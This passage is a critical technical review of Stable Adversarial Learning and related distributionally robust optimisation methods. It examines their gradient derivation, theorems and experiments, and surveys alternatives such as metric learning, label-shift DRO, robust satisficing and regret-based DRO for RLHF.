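where Diag puts the entries of a vector on the diagonal of a matrix. This doesn't match the stated cost. The derivative of wᵢ²(x̃ᵢ − xᵢ)² with respect to x̃ᵢ is 2wᵢ²(x̃ᵢ − xᵢ), and differentiating this with respect to wᵢ gives 4wᵢ(x̃ᵢ − xᵢ). Each entry of the sum should therefore be −4sλwᵢ(x̃ᵢ − xᵢ). The printed version would be right for a cost that is linear in the weights, Σ wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)². A later formula in the journal version also fits the linear cost, so the authors may have used it at some stage.

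The slip, a missing factor of 2wᵢ, has limited consequences. The factor is positive and the same for every training example, so omitting it doesn't change the direction in which each weight moves. At the start, when all weights are 1, the omission halves the step. Later it changes how fast the weights move relative to one another, and may lead training to a different solution. The printed formula is the derivative with respect to wᵢ², under the same approximation. Since wᵢ ≥ 1 exactly when wᵢ² ≥ 1, both forms of the cost allow the same collection of balls. The results for the worked example and the paper's theorems about the ball don't depend on this derivative.

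The approximation itself may matter more. If the uphill steps have converged after moving feature i by a distance δ, and the slope of the loss is constant, the true derivative of δ with respect to wᵢ stays at −2δ/wᵢ however many more steps follow. But the printed sum keeps growing with every step, as would the corrected one.

Liu and colleagues tested the approximate gradient by comparing the drop in R after one update with the drop after an equally large step in a random direction. Their update did better than 99.4% of 1,000 random directions. This is a fairly weak test when there are many features, because most random directions are then nearly perpendicular to the true gradient. For small steps, a direction 44 degrees from the best one would also do better than 99.4% of random directions with 10 features, as would a direction 76 degrees away with 100 features.

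### Which weights the objective selects

Even an exact gradient would help only if the right weights minimize R. To test this in the worked example, the table compares three predictors trained at k = 1: ERM, the stable predictor, and the predictor that results when V rather than S has unlimited weight. When ρ is at least 1, this last predictor drops S and predicts 2V/3.

| Training environments | Predictor | Average error | Gap | Value of R |
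|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 and k = −1 | (S + V)/2 | 2 | 3 | 2 + 3α |
| | S | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| | 2V/3 | 3.33 | 5.33 | 3.33 + 5.33α |
| k = 1 and k = 0.9 | (S + V)/2 | 0.53 | 0.055 | 0.53 + 0.055α |
| | S | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| | 2V/3 | 0.72 | 0.098 | 0.72 + 0.098α |

When the correlation reverses between environments, the stable predictor has the lowest R for every α, including zero, so the gap term isn't necessary. Averaging over environments with equal weight is enough, and ERM on equal amounts of data from k = 1 and k = −1 would also return S.

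When the environments are similar, R is lower for S than for the ERM predictor only if α exceeds about 8.6. More worryingly, protecting V, which gives the predictor 2V/3, leads to a lower R than protecting S for any α below about 2.9, because V is the better single predictor in both environments. SAL could then learn weights that protect V instead of S. At k = −1, 2V/3 has an error of 6, compared with 3.5 for the ERM predictor.

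We can also ask when it stops being worthwhile to add a little of V to the stable predictor. A small coefficient b on V lowers the average error by about 2k̄b, where k̄ is the average of the two values of k, and widens the gap by about 2|k₁ − k₂|b. The addition therefore stops paying once

α ≥ |k̄| / |k₁ − k₂|

This threshold is 0 when the environments have k = 1 and k = −1, and 9.5 when they have k = 1 and k = 0.9. α has to be larger when the environments differ less. Average error on held-out data from the same environments can't be used to choose α, because V improves predictions there.

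### What the theorems establish

The first theorem in the journal version concerns the guarantee that remains when λ is fixed. Let P* be the distribution of the perturbed examples and ρ̂ its distance from the training sample P̂. With φ_λ as before, but computed with the weighted cost, the theorem states

worst-case loss at radius ρ̂ = E_P̂[φ_λ] + λρ̂ = E_P*[loss] + λρ̂

The first equality is correct, but the second counts λρ̂ twice. Since φ_λ already subtracts λ times the transport cost, E_P̂[φ_λ] = E_P*[loss] − λρ̂. The worst-case loss is therefore E_P*[loss], as in the result by Sinha and colleagues. For the ERM predictor in the worked example, with equal weights and λ = 1, the true worst case is 2, but the last expression gives 3.

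Training never uses this expression, and P* is still the worst distribution in its ball. The mistake only affects guarantees computed from the last expression, which would be valid upper bounds but too high by λρ̂.

The journal version also gives a bound with the usual term for sampling error, but its proof treats the weights as fixed in advance. SAL learns the weights from the same data, so a complete guarantee would also have to account for how they are learned.

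Liu and colleagues describe their second theorem, on what they call compactness, as their main theoretical contribution. They prove that if at least one weight exceeds 1, the weighted ball is strictly smaller than the unweighted ball of the same radius. Because all weights are at least 1, weighting never lowers the transport cost of a move, so every distribution in the weighted ball is also in the unweighted one. The reverse fails if w_S > 1, since moving S by √ρ in every example, with V and Y unchanged, gives a distribution exactly on the edge of the unweighted ball but outside the weighted one. They also prove, in the same theorem, that features with weight 1 can still move as far as the full radius allows.

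Two of the printed assumptions also contradict each other. One places a distribution at distance zero from the training distribution, and the other requires the same distribution to differ from it. The first was presumably meant to set the distance to ρ, which fits the description of the distribution as lying on the boundary.

The theorem holds for any weights of at least 1, including wrong ones, because the ball shrinks by construction. A smaller ρ would also shrink it. The theorem doesn't establish whether the smaller set still contains the test distribution, which is what matters. If SAL gave the weight of 10 to V instead of S, the reversal at k = −1 would be at distance 800 instead of 8. The ball would be just as "compact" but wouldn't protect against that shift.

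Even the right weights exclude some shifts. If S has unlimited weight, neither S nor Y can change, so every distribution in the ball has the same joint distribution of S and Y as the training data. A test set in which the values of S occur with different frequencies is outside the ball at any radius. This is harmless if the model has learned the correct function of S, but it can matter if the model fits a straight line to a curved relation, because the best line depends on which values of S are common.

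The third theorem addresses whether the learned weights are the right ones. It is for linear models and makes two assumptions:

- in each environment, using V as well as S lowers the best achievable loss by at most δ_S;
- any predictor with a positive coefficient on V has losses that differ by more than δ_V between some two environments.

By the theorem, the predictor that minimises R ignores V if α > δ_S/δ_V. The paper calls this easy to prove and gives no details. Presumably, using V can lower the average loss by at most δ_S but adds more than αδ_V to the gap term. If the stable predictor has no gap of its own, it must have the lower total.

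But the second assumption rules that out. It requires the gap to exceed δ_V however small the coefficient on V is. Losses change smoothly with the coefficients, so the stable predictor must also have a gap of at least δ_V. The worked example doesn't satisfy this assumption because, with k = 1 and −1, the predictor (1 − b)S + bV has a gap of 4b(1 + b), which shrinks to zero as b does.

A predictor can rely heavily on V and still have no gap. For example, 0.72S + 0.68V has an error of about 0.72 at both k = 1 and k = 0.9, but its error at k = −1 is above 4. No choice of weights in SAL leads to this predictor, because the penalty can only pull S's coefficient below its least-squares value for the given coefficient on V, and that value is about a third here. Minimising R over all linear predictors would not rule it out. A third environment with another value of k would reveal a gap, because the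 error is a quadratic function of k and can't be the same at three values of k unless b is zero.

In the last part of the theorem, the radius and the weight on S both grow without bound. If the weight grows fast enough, the penalty on S's coefficient vanishes, the penalty on V's becomes overwhelming, and the predictor approaches the stable one. The calculation with S protected gives exactly the stable predictor at a radius of only 1. Both results assume the right weights, so neither shows that the algorithm will find them.

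### What the method needs from the data

SAL requires each training example to be labeled with its environment, and the relation between V and Y has to differ clearly among those environments. If all the data came from a single environment, the gap would always be zero. *Heterogeneous Risk Minimization* (2021) describes a related method that works without environment labels.

The features also have to separate into stable and unstable ones. Suppose the dataset recorded S + V and S − V instead of S and V. It would contain the same information, but both features would be partly unstable. Penalizing changes in S more than changes in V would then require a penalty that depends on how the two recorded features change together. Separate weights can't express this, but the full matrix in Blanchet and colleagues' formula could. Pixels have the same problem, because a given pixel may show the bird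 in one photograph and the background in the next. In the conference paper, Liu and colleagues restrict their theory to raw features and leave learned representations for later work.

A less obvious requirement is that the target should be about equally noisy in every environment. Suppose the variance of ε is 3 in the environment with k = 1 and 1 in the one with k = −1. S still has the same relation to Y in both, but the stable predictor has errors of 3 and 1, so R is 2 + 2α. ERM on equal amounts of data from the two environments gives S + V/4, with errors of 1.81 and 1.69, so R is 1.75 + 0.125α. The stable predictor has the higher R for every α, and the gap grows as α increases. If k in the noisier environment later changes to −1, the error of S + V/4 there rises to about 4.8, while the error of S stays at 3.

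Finally, the model must not fit the training data too closely. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) studies a penalty that also depends on how losses differ between environments. In its experiments with coloured digits, a network trained long enough by ERM fitted every environment almost perfectly, so the differences in loss nearly disappeared. The penalty then no longer gave a useful training signal, even though the network still relied on colour. The gap term in SAL would have the same problem with a large network, unless it were computed on held-out examples from each environment.

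## What the Stable Adversarial Learning experiments found

Liu and colleagues tested SAL on simulated data, house prices, incomes and coloured digits, and in each case it did best on average under shift. The first draft, *Invariant Adversarial Learning for Distributional Robustness* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2020), describes the same method under another name, and conference and journal papers followed. Some of the experiments changed between versions, and the differences help show how much the results depend on tuning.

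### The toy regression

The simplest simulation resembles the worked example, with a curved relation between S and Y:

Y = 5S + S² + ε₁
V = kY + ε₂

The training data are 180 points with k = 1 and 20 points with k = −0.1. The test environments have nine values of k, from −2 to 2. All the models are linear, so none can represent the S² term.

Liu and colleagues show the results only as charts. At a radius of 20, SAL had the lowest error and the most even performance across environments. Wasserstein DRO was more even than ERM but had a much higher average error, because it shrank the coefficients of both features. SAL reduced the coefficient of V and left that of S almost unchanged, as intended.

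Because V is an effect of Y, this simulation breaks SAL's assumption, as the worked example does, but the violation is mild. If the printed noise parameters are variances, least squares without an intercept gives V a coefficient of about 0.46 on data with k = 1. Adding an S² term to the model would reduce that coefficient to 0.09, so V mostly substitutes for the missing term.

ERM and Wasserstein DRO pooled the training data, only 10% of which came from the second environment, whereas SAL's objective for the weights counts both environments equally. The comparison omits a simple alternative, ERM with the two environments weighted equally, so the table shows how it would perform. The figures are exact squared errors for unlimited data, under the same reading of the noise parameters.

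| Predictor | Coefficient of S | Coefficient of V | Average test error | Error at k = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, pooled data | 3.92 | 0.24 | 2.79 | 8.04 |
| ERM, equal weight per environment | 4.83 | 0.07 | 0.99 | 1.53 |
| Best linear predictor from S alone | 5 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

Pooled ERM has a higher error than the stable predictor, and weighting the environments equally removes more than 90% of that excess. Much of SAL's advantage over ERM in this test could therefore come from using environment labels, without any adversarial training.

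Under the same assumptions, the radius of 20 is also too small to cover the four test environments with negative k. The worst-case guarantee doesn't apply to them, so good performance there comes from having learned a small coefficient on V.

### Selection bias

In the second simulation, S and V start out independent, and a selection rule creates the correlation between V and the target. Y equals f(S) plus noise, where f contains a product of three stable features that a linear model can't represent. The simulation keeps each candidate point with probability

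|r|^(−5·|f(S) − sign(r)·V|)

With r = 2, the simulation keeps a point with probability 50% if V is 0.2 away from f(S) and 3% if V is 1 away. A larger |r| makes the correlation stronger, and a negative r reverses it. Selection depends only on the inputs, so Y|X never changes and the simulation meets SAL's assumption exactly. V helps a linear model only by substituting for the product term that the model lacks.

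The main setting has 2,000 training points, 95% from an environment with positive r and 5% from one with r = −1.1. The table gives the average and, in brackets, the standard deviation of the error across ten test environments with r between −3 and 3.

| Method | r = 1.5 | r = 1.7 | r = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAL | 0.450 (0.019) | 0.449 (0.015) | 0.452 (0.017) |
| ERM | 0.484 (0.058) | 0.561 (0.124) | 0.572 (0.140) |
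| Wasserstein DRO | 0.482 (0.044) | 0.550 (0.114) | 0.532 (0.112) |
| IRM, first draft | 0.494 (0.083) | 0.537 (0.133) | 0.596 (0.191) |
| IRM, journal version | 0.475 (0.014) | 0.464 (0.015) | 0.477 (0.015) |

At r = 2.0, SAL's error is 21% lower than ERM's and 15% lower than Wasserstein DRO's. SAL's error hardly changes with r, while ERM's error rises as the correlation in training becomes stronger. Lasso and ridge regression, two standard ways of penalising large coefficients, do about as well as ERM.

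The two rows for IRM differ because Liu and colleagues tried different ranges for its penalty weight, which the user must choose. In the first draft, they tried values up to 0.9, found IRM inaccurate and unstable, and attributed this to its need for diverse training environments. For the journal version, they tried values up to 10,000. IRM then performed as evenly as SAL, and SAL's lead over IRM at r = 2.0 shrank from 0.144 to 0.025. The results for ERM, Wasserstein DRO and SAL stayed the same.

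SAL still has a consistent but modest advantage over IRM. In three further settings with 500 to 4,000 training points, SAL's error was between 0.448 and 0.454, compared with 0.459 to 0.464 for the retuned IRM. When selection acted on three unstable features instead of one, SAL's errors were about 0.41, compared with 0.458 for IRM. ERM's error ranged from 0.440 to 0.489 in that setting, and was lower than IRM's when the second environment supplied 10% of the data.

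### When the target causes the unstable features

The third simulation generates the unstable features from Y, as in the toy regression, but weakens the link in the test environments instead of reversing it. The noise parameter for V is 0.2, 0.5 and 1 in the three training environments and rises from 3 to 15 over the seven test environments. One setting has five stable and five unstable features, and the other has nine stable and one unstable. The table averages the errors that Liu and colleagues report, each an average over 15 runs. Some of their printed test errors for the second setting appear to be out of order, but this doesn't affect an average over all seven environments.

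| Method | 5 unstable: training | 5 unstable: test | 1 unstable: training | 1 unstable: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.309 | 0.668 | 0.283 | 0.482 |
| Lasso | 0.308 | 0.686 | 0.316 | 0.438 |
| Wasserstein DRO | 0.337 | 0.925 | 0.315 | 0.506 |
| IRM | 0.303 | 0.433 | 0.314 | 0.363 |
| SAL | 0.328 | 0.415 | 0.287 | 0.289 |

SAL succeeds most clearly with one unstable feature. Its error is practically the same in training and test environments, and its test error is 20% below IRM's. With five unstable features, its lead over IRM is only 4%, and IRM is slightly better in the test environment closest to the training data, with an error of 0.345 to SAL's 0.358.

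SAL's robustness makes it somewhat less accurate where V is most informative. In the first training environment with five unstable features, its error is 0.324, compared with 0.281 for ERM. SAL still did well in this simulation, even though the simulation also breaks the method's assumption.

Liu and colleagues attribute the poor results of Wasserstein DRO to over-pessimism, but the errors look more like those of a predictor that relies too much on V, the other fault of the unweighted ball in the worked example. An over-pessimistic predictor makes low-confidence predictions, so it should also do badly on the training environments. With five unstable features, Wasserstein DRO's error was 0.282 in the first training environment, almost the same as ERM's, and rose to 1.165 in the last test environment.

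Tuning may also explain part of the gap. The journal version considered only radii from 1 to 100 for Wasserstein DRO and chose among them using validation data from the training environments. ERM is equivalent to Wasserstein DRO with a radius of zero, and it had lower error in the training environments. A search that included much smaller radii would probably have selected something close to ERM, whose average test error is 0.668, compared with 0.925 for Wasserstein DRO. The experimental section doesn't give search ranges for SAL's settings.

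### Accuracy and confidence as the radius grows

The most direct evidence of over-pessimism comes from a classification version of the selection-bias simulation. The target is 1 if the original Y is at least zero and 0 otherwise. There are again 2,000 training points, 95% of them from the first environment, and selection acts on one unstable feature. Liu and colleagues measure confidence as the average probability that the classifier assigns to whichever class it considers more likely:

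confidence = E[max(f(X), 1 − f(X))]

For two classes, this is 0.5 when the classifier has no preference and 1 when it is always certain.

| Radius | Wasserstein DRO: accuracy | Wasserstein DRO: confidence | SAL: accuracy | SAL: confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.765 | 0.702 | 0.799 | 0.759 |
| 0.1 | 0.581 | 0.585 | 0.812 | 0.785 |
| 1 | 0.377 | 0.529 | 0.818 | 0.811 |
| 10 | 0.361 | 0.504 | 0.824 | 0.817 |

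As the radius grows, the Wasserstein DRO classifier comes close to giving both classes the same probability, while SAL becomes more accurate and more confident. SAL's confidence also stays close to its accuracy, as it should in a classifier that outputs probabilities. At the largest radius, SAL's confidence and accuracy differ by less than 0.01.

The classifier with 0.504 confidence has an accuracy of 0.361, so its slight preferences are wrong more often than right. Liu and colleagues describe it as guessing at random, but random guessing would be right about half the time. If its preferences follow V, we would expect accuracy below half where the correlation has reversed. The table doesn't separate the test environments, so it can't confirm this explanation.

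The comparison uses the same radius for each method rather than the radius at which each is most accurate. Wasserstein DRO was most accurate at the smallest radius, 0.01, and may have been more accurate still below it. At 0.01, its accuracy was 3.4 percentage points below SAL's at the same radius and 5.9 points below SAL's best. The gap was much larger at a radius of 10, which is evidence that SAL is less sensitive to the choice of radius. This is useful in practice because users seldom know how large the shift will be.

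*Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect such a penalty. According to the paper, real shifts often do not point in the direction that raises the loss most, so DRO incurs this penalty to protect against distributions that do not occur. When the shift does follow that direction, a larger radius can improve the guarantee. The selection-bias simulation shifts V but leaves the relation between S and Y unchanged, which favours SAL's narrower set.

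### House prices and incomes

The first test on real data was to predict house prices in King County, Washington, from 17 features such as the number of bedrooms and the floor area. The houses were all for sale in 2014 and 2015, but were built between 1900 and 2015. Liu and colleagues trained on houses built in the 1900s and 1910s, treating each decade as an environment, and tested on houses from later periods. They reasoned that architectural fashions change, so the relation between some features and the price may depend on when a house was built.

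SAL had the lowest average error and the smallest spread across periods. The journal version divides the houses into six periods, and SAL had the advantage from the third onward. In the first two, where the shift is slight, it did worse than IRM and Wasserstein DRO. In the first draft, which used twelve periods, SAL similarly did worse than ERM and Wasserstein DRO in the early periods. Both versions present these results as charts.

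The year of construction is also one of the 17 inputs. A linear model trained on houses built before 1920 therefore extends any trend it finds in that input by almost a century. A steep trend would produce large errors for recent houses even if fashions had no effect on prices. SAL may have done well by penalising that input's coefficient. Repeating the test without the year of construction would show how much of the gain depends on it.

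The other real dataset, Adult, contains personal details from an American census. The task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Liu and colleagues divided the data into ten environments by demographic attributes. They trained on 693 people from the first environment and 200 from the second, and used 100 from both for validation. SAL had a slightly higher error rate than its competitors in the first environment but the lowest in all eight environments not used in training.

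These results show that SAL can help outside simulations, but the evidence is limited. The income model was trained on data from fewer than 900 people, and with so little data, a penalty on coefficients can improve predictions by reducing overfitting as well as by handling shift. The experiments also used only one choice of training environments for each dataset, so it is unclear whether SAL would still outperform the other methods if, for example, the income model were trained on two other groups.

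### Coloured digits

The conference paper adds a variant of Colored MNIST, a test in which the colour of a handwritten digit predicts its label during training but misleads the classifier later. Liu and colleagues report these average accuracies over ten runs:

| Method | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| ERM | 0.085 |
| Wasserstein DRO | 0.48 |
| Random guessing | 0.50 |
| IRM | 0.51 |
| SAL | 0.57 |

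ERM's accuracy of 8.5% suggests that it relied almost entirely on colour, which indicated the wrong label in most test images. SAL largely avoided this and did better than the other methods. But the experiment gives 20% of the images a wrong label at random, so a classifier that recognised every digit and ignored colour would reach about 80%. SAL's accuracy was less than a quarter of the way from guessing to that level. Most of its improvement over ERM came from no longer following colour, and there is little sign that it learned to recognise the digits.

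In this test, a separate first stage learned the image features that SAL used, and it may have mixed colour and shape in ways that SAL's weights can't separate. A weak result could therefore be due to the features as much as to SAL. The printed colour probabilities include −1.0, which is impossible, so the exact set-up is uncertain. The 2022 revision of the journal version omits the experiment.

### Evidence from other researchers

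No one appears to have independently replicated SAL or included it in a later comparison. *Sample Weight Averaging for Stable Prediction* (2025) again uses house prices in six periods and the Adult dataset, but it tests whether averaging sample weights improves existing reweighting methods, so its results do not show how SAL would compare with them. The SAL papers do not compare SAL with a reweighting method for stable learning or a method that trains for the worst environment, although both address the same problem.

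A newer test supports part of the case against plain Wasserstein DRO. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) compared it with a method that allows for changes in group proportions and gives smaller groups a larger radius. The test data came from Waterbirds and CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, with the minority groups altered. The new method's worst-group accuracy was 93.7% on Waterbirds and 72.1% on CelebA, and Wasserstein DRO did significantly worse at every radius tested. Unlike the SAL simulations, this comparison covered a wide range of radii, so one badly chosen value can't explain the result. However, the new method also uses group information that plain Wasserstein DRO lacks, so the gap doesn't measure over-pessimism alone.

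Comparisons on tabular data are also a reason to be cautious about the size of SAL's gains over ERM. In *Wild-Tab* (2023), a benchmark for tabular regression, ERM often did about as well as specialised methods. In one weather-prediction setting, its error on shifted data was 1.615, compared with 1.62 for IRM. SAL has not been tested in this way, on larger datasets and with shifts that its developers did not choose.

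## Other ways to keep the worst case realistic

SAL needs training data from several labelled environments, which many datasets lack. Other methods make DRO less pessimistic by learning the transport cost from a different signal, restricting the worst case to inputs that resemble real data, letting only part of the distribution change, or replacing the worst-case loss with another objective.

### Learning the transport cost without environments

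Blanchet and colleagues learn the cost from the class labels, using a technique called metric learning. They pair each training example with its nearest neighbours and look for a distance that puts pairs with the same label close together and pairs with different labels far apart. The squared distance between x and x′ is (x − x′)ᵀΛ(x − x′), and they choose the matrix Λ by solving

minimise over Λ: total squared distance between same-label pairs, subject to a total of at least 1 between different-label pairs

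This distance then serves as the transport cost. Moving an example in a direction that separates the classes has a high cost, so the worst case mostly perturbs examples in uninformative directions.

Blanchet and colleagues tested the method on six public datasets, with 20 to 150 training examples each and 200 random splits. On all six, its test loss was lower than that of logistic regression with a penalty on the absolute values of the coefficients. Accuracy rose from 81.1% to 88.7% on the dataset with the most inputs, but was slightly lower on two others. The splits were random, so training and test data had the same distribution, and the results don't show whether the method helps under distribution shift.

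The worked example shows what can go wrong under a shift if we treat positive and negative values of Y as two classes and compare random pairs instead of neighbours. The objective and the constraint are both linear in Λ, so the solution puts the whole cost on the direction that best separates the classes. At k = 1 that direction is S + V, the combination ERM uses. Moving in any other direction has zero cost, so the only predictors left are t(S + V)/2, with t between 0 and 1. Their error at k = −1 is 2 + t + t²/2, which is at least 2, while S alone has an error of 1. A follow-up, *Doubly Robust Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2017), calibrates the cost by robust optimisation but still learns it from the training data.

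The transport cost can also depend on how well the resulting decisions work. Wu, Ning and Shi (2025) do this in *Distributionally Robust Control with End-to-End Statistically Guaranteed Metric Learning* for controllers of systems subject to random disturbances, such as an inventory with uncertain demand. An inner problem finds the robust controller for a given matrix, and an outer problem adjusts the matrix to lower the controller's running cost over a range of starting states. SAL has the same two levels, but its outer problem improves performance across environments instead of lowering a running cost.

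The radius has to change with the matrix. Otherwise the outer problem could lower the running cost just by raising the transport cost in every direction, which would shrink the uncertainty set to almost nothing. SAL avoids this by fixing its smallest weight at 1. Wu and colleagues adjust the radius and prove that the set still contains the true distribution of disturbances with high probability. They report better control than with an ordinary Wasserstein ball in a numerical example and an inventory problem. However, the proof assumes that future disturbances follow the same distribution as the recorded ones, so it covers sampling error but not a later shift.

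### Keeping the worst case near the data

An ordinary Wasserstein ball can move examples into regions where real data never occur. Blanchet and colleagues give an example with two classes that lie along a curved band, where some negative examples are close to positive ones in a straight line but far from them along the band. A ball with a small radius is enough to move a negative example across the gap when distance is measured in a straight line, but the same move needs a large radius when distance is measured along the band.

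The geometry-based DRO that Liu and colleagues developed in 2022 and 2023 applies a similar idea. It links neighbouring training examples in a graph and moves probability only along the links. It also discounts noisy points, such as mislabelled examples, which would otherwise get extra weight. Its weakness is that, as with f-divergence balls, probability can only move between existing examples.

Unlabelled examples can supply realistic inputs. Blanchet and colleagues suggest building on a method in which the worst-case distribution can put probability only on the labelled training examples and on unlabelled inputs with guessed labels. Frogner and colleagues also use unlabelled examples to narrow the uncertainty set. This approach is most attractive when the unlabelled inputs come from the place where the predictor will be used.

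But knowing the new inputs may not be enough. In the worked example, the covariance of S and V equals k, so we could detect the reversal using unlabelled data from the environment with k = −1. Suppose we keep only those distributions in the ball whose inputs match the new ones. The set still needs a radius of 8 to contain the true test distribution. At that radius, it also contains a distribution in which the new inputs are independent of Y. We can construct this distribution by replacing each training input with a random draw from the new inputs. The average squared distance moved is the sum of all the variances, (1 + 3) + (1 + 3) = 8. No predictor can have an error below 2 on that distribution, so always guessing zero still has the best guarantee. To improve on that guarantee, we need to assume something about how the labels relate to the new inputs.

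### Letting only the label frequencies change

Label shift supplies such an assumption, because P(X|Y) stays fixed. With unlabelled test data, one can then estimate the new label frequencies and reweight the training examples to match. Zhang, Menon and colleagues (2020), in *Coping with Label Shift via Distributionally Robust Optimisation*, consider the case where no test data are available, or where a single model has to work in many places. They solve

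minimise over f: max over π of Σ π(y) · (average loss on class y)

where π can be any set of label frequencies within a Kullback–Leibler radius r of the training frequencies p. Training alternates between two updates. The first is an ordinary gradient step on the network, with each example weighted by π(y)/p(y). The second multiplies each class's frequency by a factor that grows exponentially with its loss, and pulls π back toward p if it has left the ball.

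Zhang and colleagues trained a standard image network on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Under ordinary training the average error was about 24%, but some classes had errors of around 80%. Their method lowered the error under the worst label frequencies by about 8 percentage points on training images but only about 2.5 points on validation images. The best radius was 0.1, and training became increasingly unstable at larger radii.

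Even a modest radius allows extreme class frequencies when there are many classes. At a radius of 1, Zhang and colleagues found that the worst frequencies for the ordinary network were concentrated on a few hard labels. If 1,000 classes are equally common, a radius of 0.1 can raise one class from 0.1% of the images to almost 4%, and a radius of 1 can raise it to about 22%. Few applications would see such a change, so the set of allowed frequencies can be unrealistic even though only the label frequencies change.

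Fixing π in advance didn't work either. When Zhang and colleagues trained a new network from the start on the worst frequencies they had found for the ordinary network, it did much worse on easy classes. They also found that the training radius didn't correspond to how robust the network became, even on the training images.

The restriction also excludes many real shifts. In the worked example, a change in k changes the distribution of V for a given Y, so the set would not contain the shifted distribution at any radius.

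### Setting a target loss instead of a radius

Robust satisficing replaces the radius with a target loss τ, which should be somewhat higher than the lowest achievable training loss. It then looks for the predictor whose loss rises most slowly above the target as the distribution moves away from the training data:

minimise k, subject to E_Q[loss] ≤ τ + k · W(Q, P) for every distribution Q

The smallest possible k is called the fragility. The method allows larger shifts to do more damage, but only in proportion to their size, so it no longer needs a boundary between distributions that count and distributions that don't.

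*Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* gives an example with a single decision x between 0 and 1 and a loss of |1 − xz|. In training, z is always 1. ERM and DRO with any radius below 1 both give x = 1, which has zero training loss. Robust satisficing with a target of 0.6 gives x = 0.4. If z later rises to 3, the loss is 0.2 with robust satisficing and 2 with the other two methods. But robust satisficing has the higher loss if z falls to 0.5 (0.8 compared with 0.5) or stays at 1 (0.6 compared with zero).

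Changing the objective in this way doesn't fix a poor transport cost. In the worked example, with the squared cost used so far, robust satisficing and DRO choose from the same family of predictors. If we set the target to 1, the error of S in every environment, robust satisficing returns about 0.24S + 0.38V. This predictor, which DRO also returns with a radius of about 0.78, has an error of 3.37 at k = −1. Robust satisficing rules out S because S only just meets the target in training, so the smallest perturbations of S would break the constraint for any finite k, even though the real shift never perturbs S.

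Cui, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning*, apply the idea to confident mistakes in classification. Suppose two classifiers both give two positive examples probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9, but the first gives two negative examples 0.2 and 0.7, while the second gives them 0.1 and 0.8. The classifiers have the same accuracy, the same number of correctly ranked pairs and the same average difference between scores (negative minus positive), but the second is more confident in its mistake. If the worst pair became more common, the average difference would rise faster for the second classifier. Fragility is meant to measure this sensitivity. Cui and colleagues report that, in tests on medical diagnosis, training for low fragility kept predictive performance competitive and lowered average costs in a simulated workflow of doctors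 and AI. The user still has to choose the target.

### Minimising regret

A high worst-case loss may come from a distribution on which every predictor does badly. Regret-based DRO therefore compares the chosen predictor with the best one for the same distribution, and minimises the largest gap:

minimise over f: max over Q in U of { E_Q[loss of f] − lowest achievable E_Q[loss] }

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) applies this to language models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a language model to write responses that score highly on a reward model, which is fitted to people's choices between responses. With enough training, the scores can keep rising while actual quality falls. The paper's uncertainty set contains reward functions near the fitted one, and the budget δ limits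 the total error in the scores for each prompt.

If rᵢ is the score of response i and πᵢ is the probability of producing it, the two objectives become

DRO: maximise Σ πᵢrᵢ − δ · (largest πᵢ)

regret: maximise Σ πᵢrᵢ − (largest value of rᵢ − δπᵢ)

The DRO penalty depends only on how concentrated the probabilities are, not on which responses score well. The regret penalty is largest when a high-scoring response has too little probability. The solutions for three possible responses and δ = 2 are as follows.

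| Response | Score | Probability under DRO | Probability under regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 33% | 53% |
| B | 0.8 | 33% | 43% |
| C | 0 | 33% | 3% |

If the scores are correct, the average reward is 0.6 under DRO and 0.88 under regret. Wang and colleagues prove that regret does at least as well as DRO whenever the reward model ranks the responses correctly, even if the scores are wrong. Regret can do worse than DRO when the ranking is wrong. If the true rewards of A and C are swapped, DRO still averages 0.6, but regret averages 0.38.

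Wang and colleagues trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model and measured its improvement with a second reward model. The peak improvement was 1.43 for the regret method, compared with 1.27 for GRPO, a standard training method, and 0.79 for DRO. The regret method did well partly because it spread its correction over several sampled responses and enlarged the budget as the language model moved away from its starting point. The reward model is likely to be less reliable farther from that point. A simpler version that gave the whole correction to one response reached 1.17, below GRPO.

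The gain over DRO is large, but the evidence comes from one small model, and no people judged the responses. Wang and colleagues also tuned the settings with a stronger reward model. Reaching the peak in practice would require knowing when to stop.

### Choosing the radius

Cross-validation is the usual way to choose a setting, and Blanchet and colleagues use it for their radius. But it can't determine how much protection a shift requires if the validation data contain no shift.

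*Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* analyses the loss on the actual test distribution, over and above the lowest achievable loss there. For DRO with an unsquared Wasserstein distance and radius r, the bound has the form

excess loss ≤ L · (distance from the test distribution to the ball) + penalty(r) + terms that don't depend on r

L is the fastest rate at which the loss can change as a data point moves. The penalty is how much the loss of the best decision for the training distribution can rise within the ball. Enlarging the ball reduces the first term until the ball contains the test distribution, but it also raises the penalty.

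A positive radius improves the bound only if the penalty grows more slowly than L per unit of radius. The example with loss |1 − xz| doesn't meet this condition. Let d be the distance between the training and test distributions. As long as r is below d, the first term is d − r and the penalty is r, so the total is d, the same as for ERM. Once r exceeds d, the total is higher.

The paper recommends setting the radius equal to the size of the shift when we know that size but not the shift's direction. For robust satisficing, it sets the target to the ERM decision's worst loss within the same ball. The bound then favours DRO, because the ball contains the test distribution and the first term disappears.

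If we know the direction of a shift but not its size, we can guess the size and work out the resulting distribution. We then set the DRO radius to the distance to that distribution, and the robust satisficing target to the loss of the ERM decision on it. Robust satisficing has the better bound when the guess is far too small, because it still limits how fast the loss grows as the shift exceeds the guess. Neither method is always better when the guess is correct or too large.

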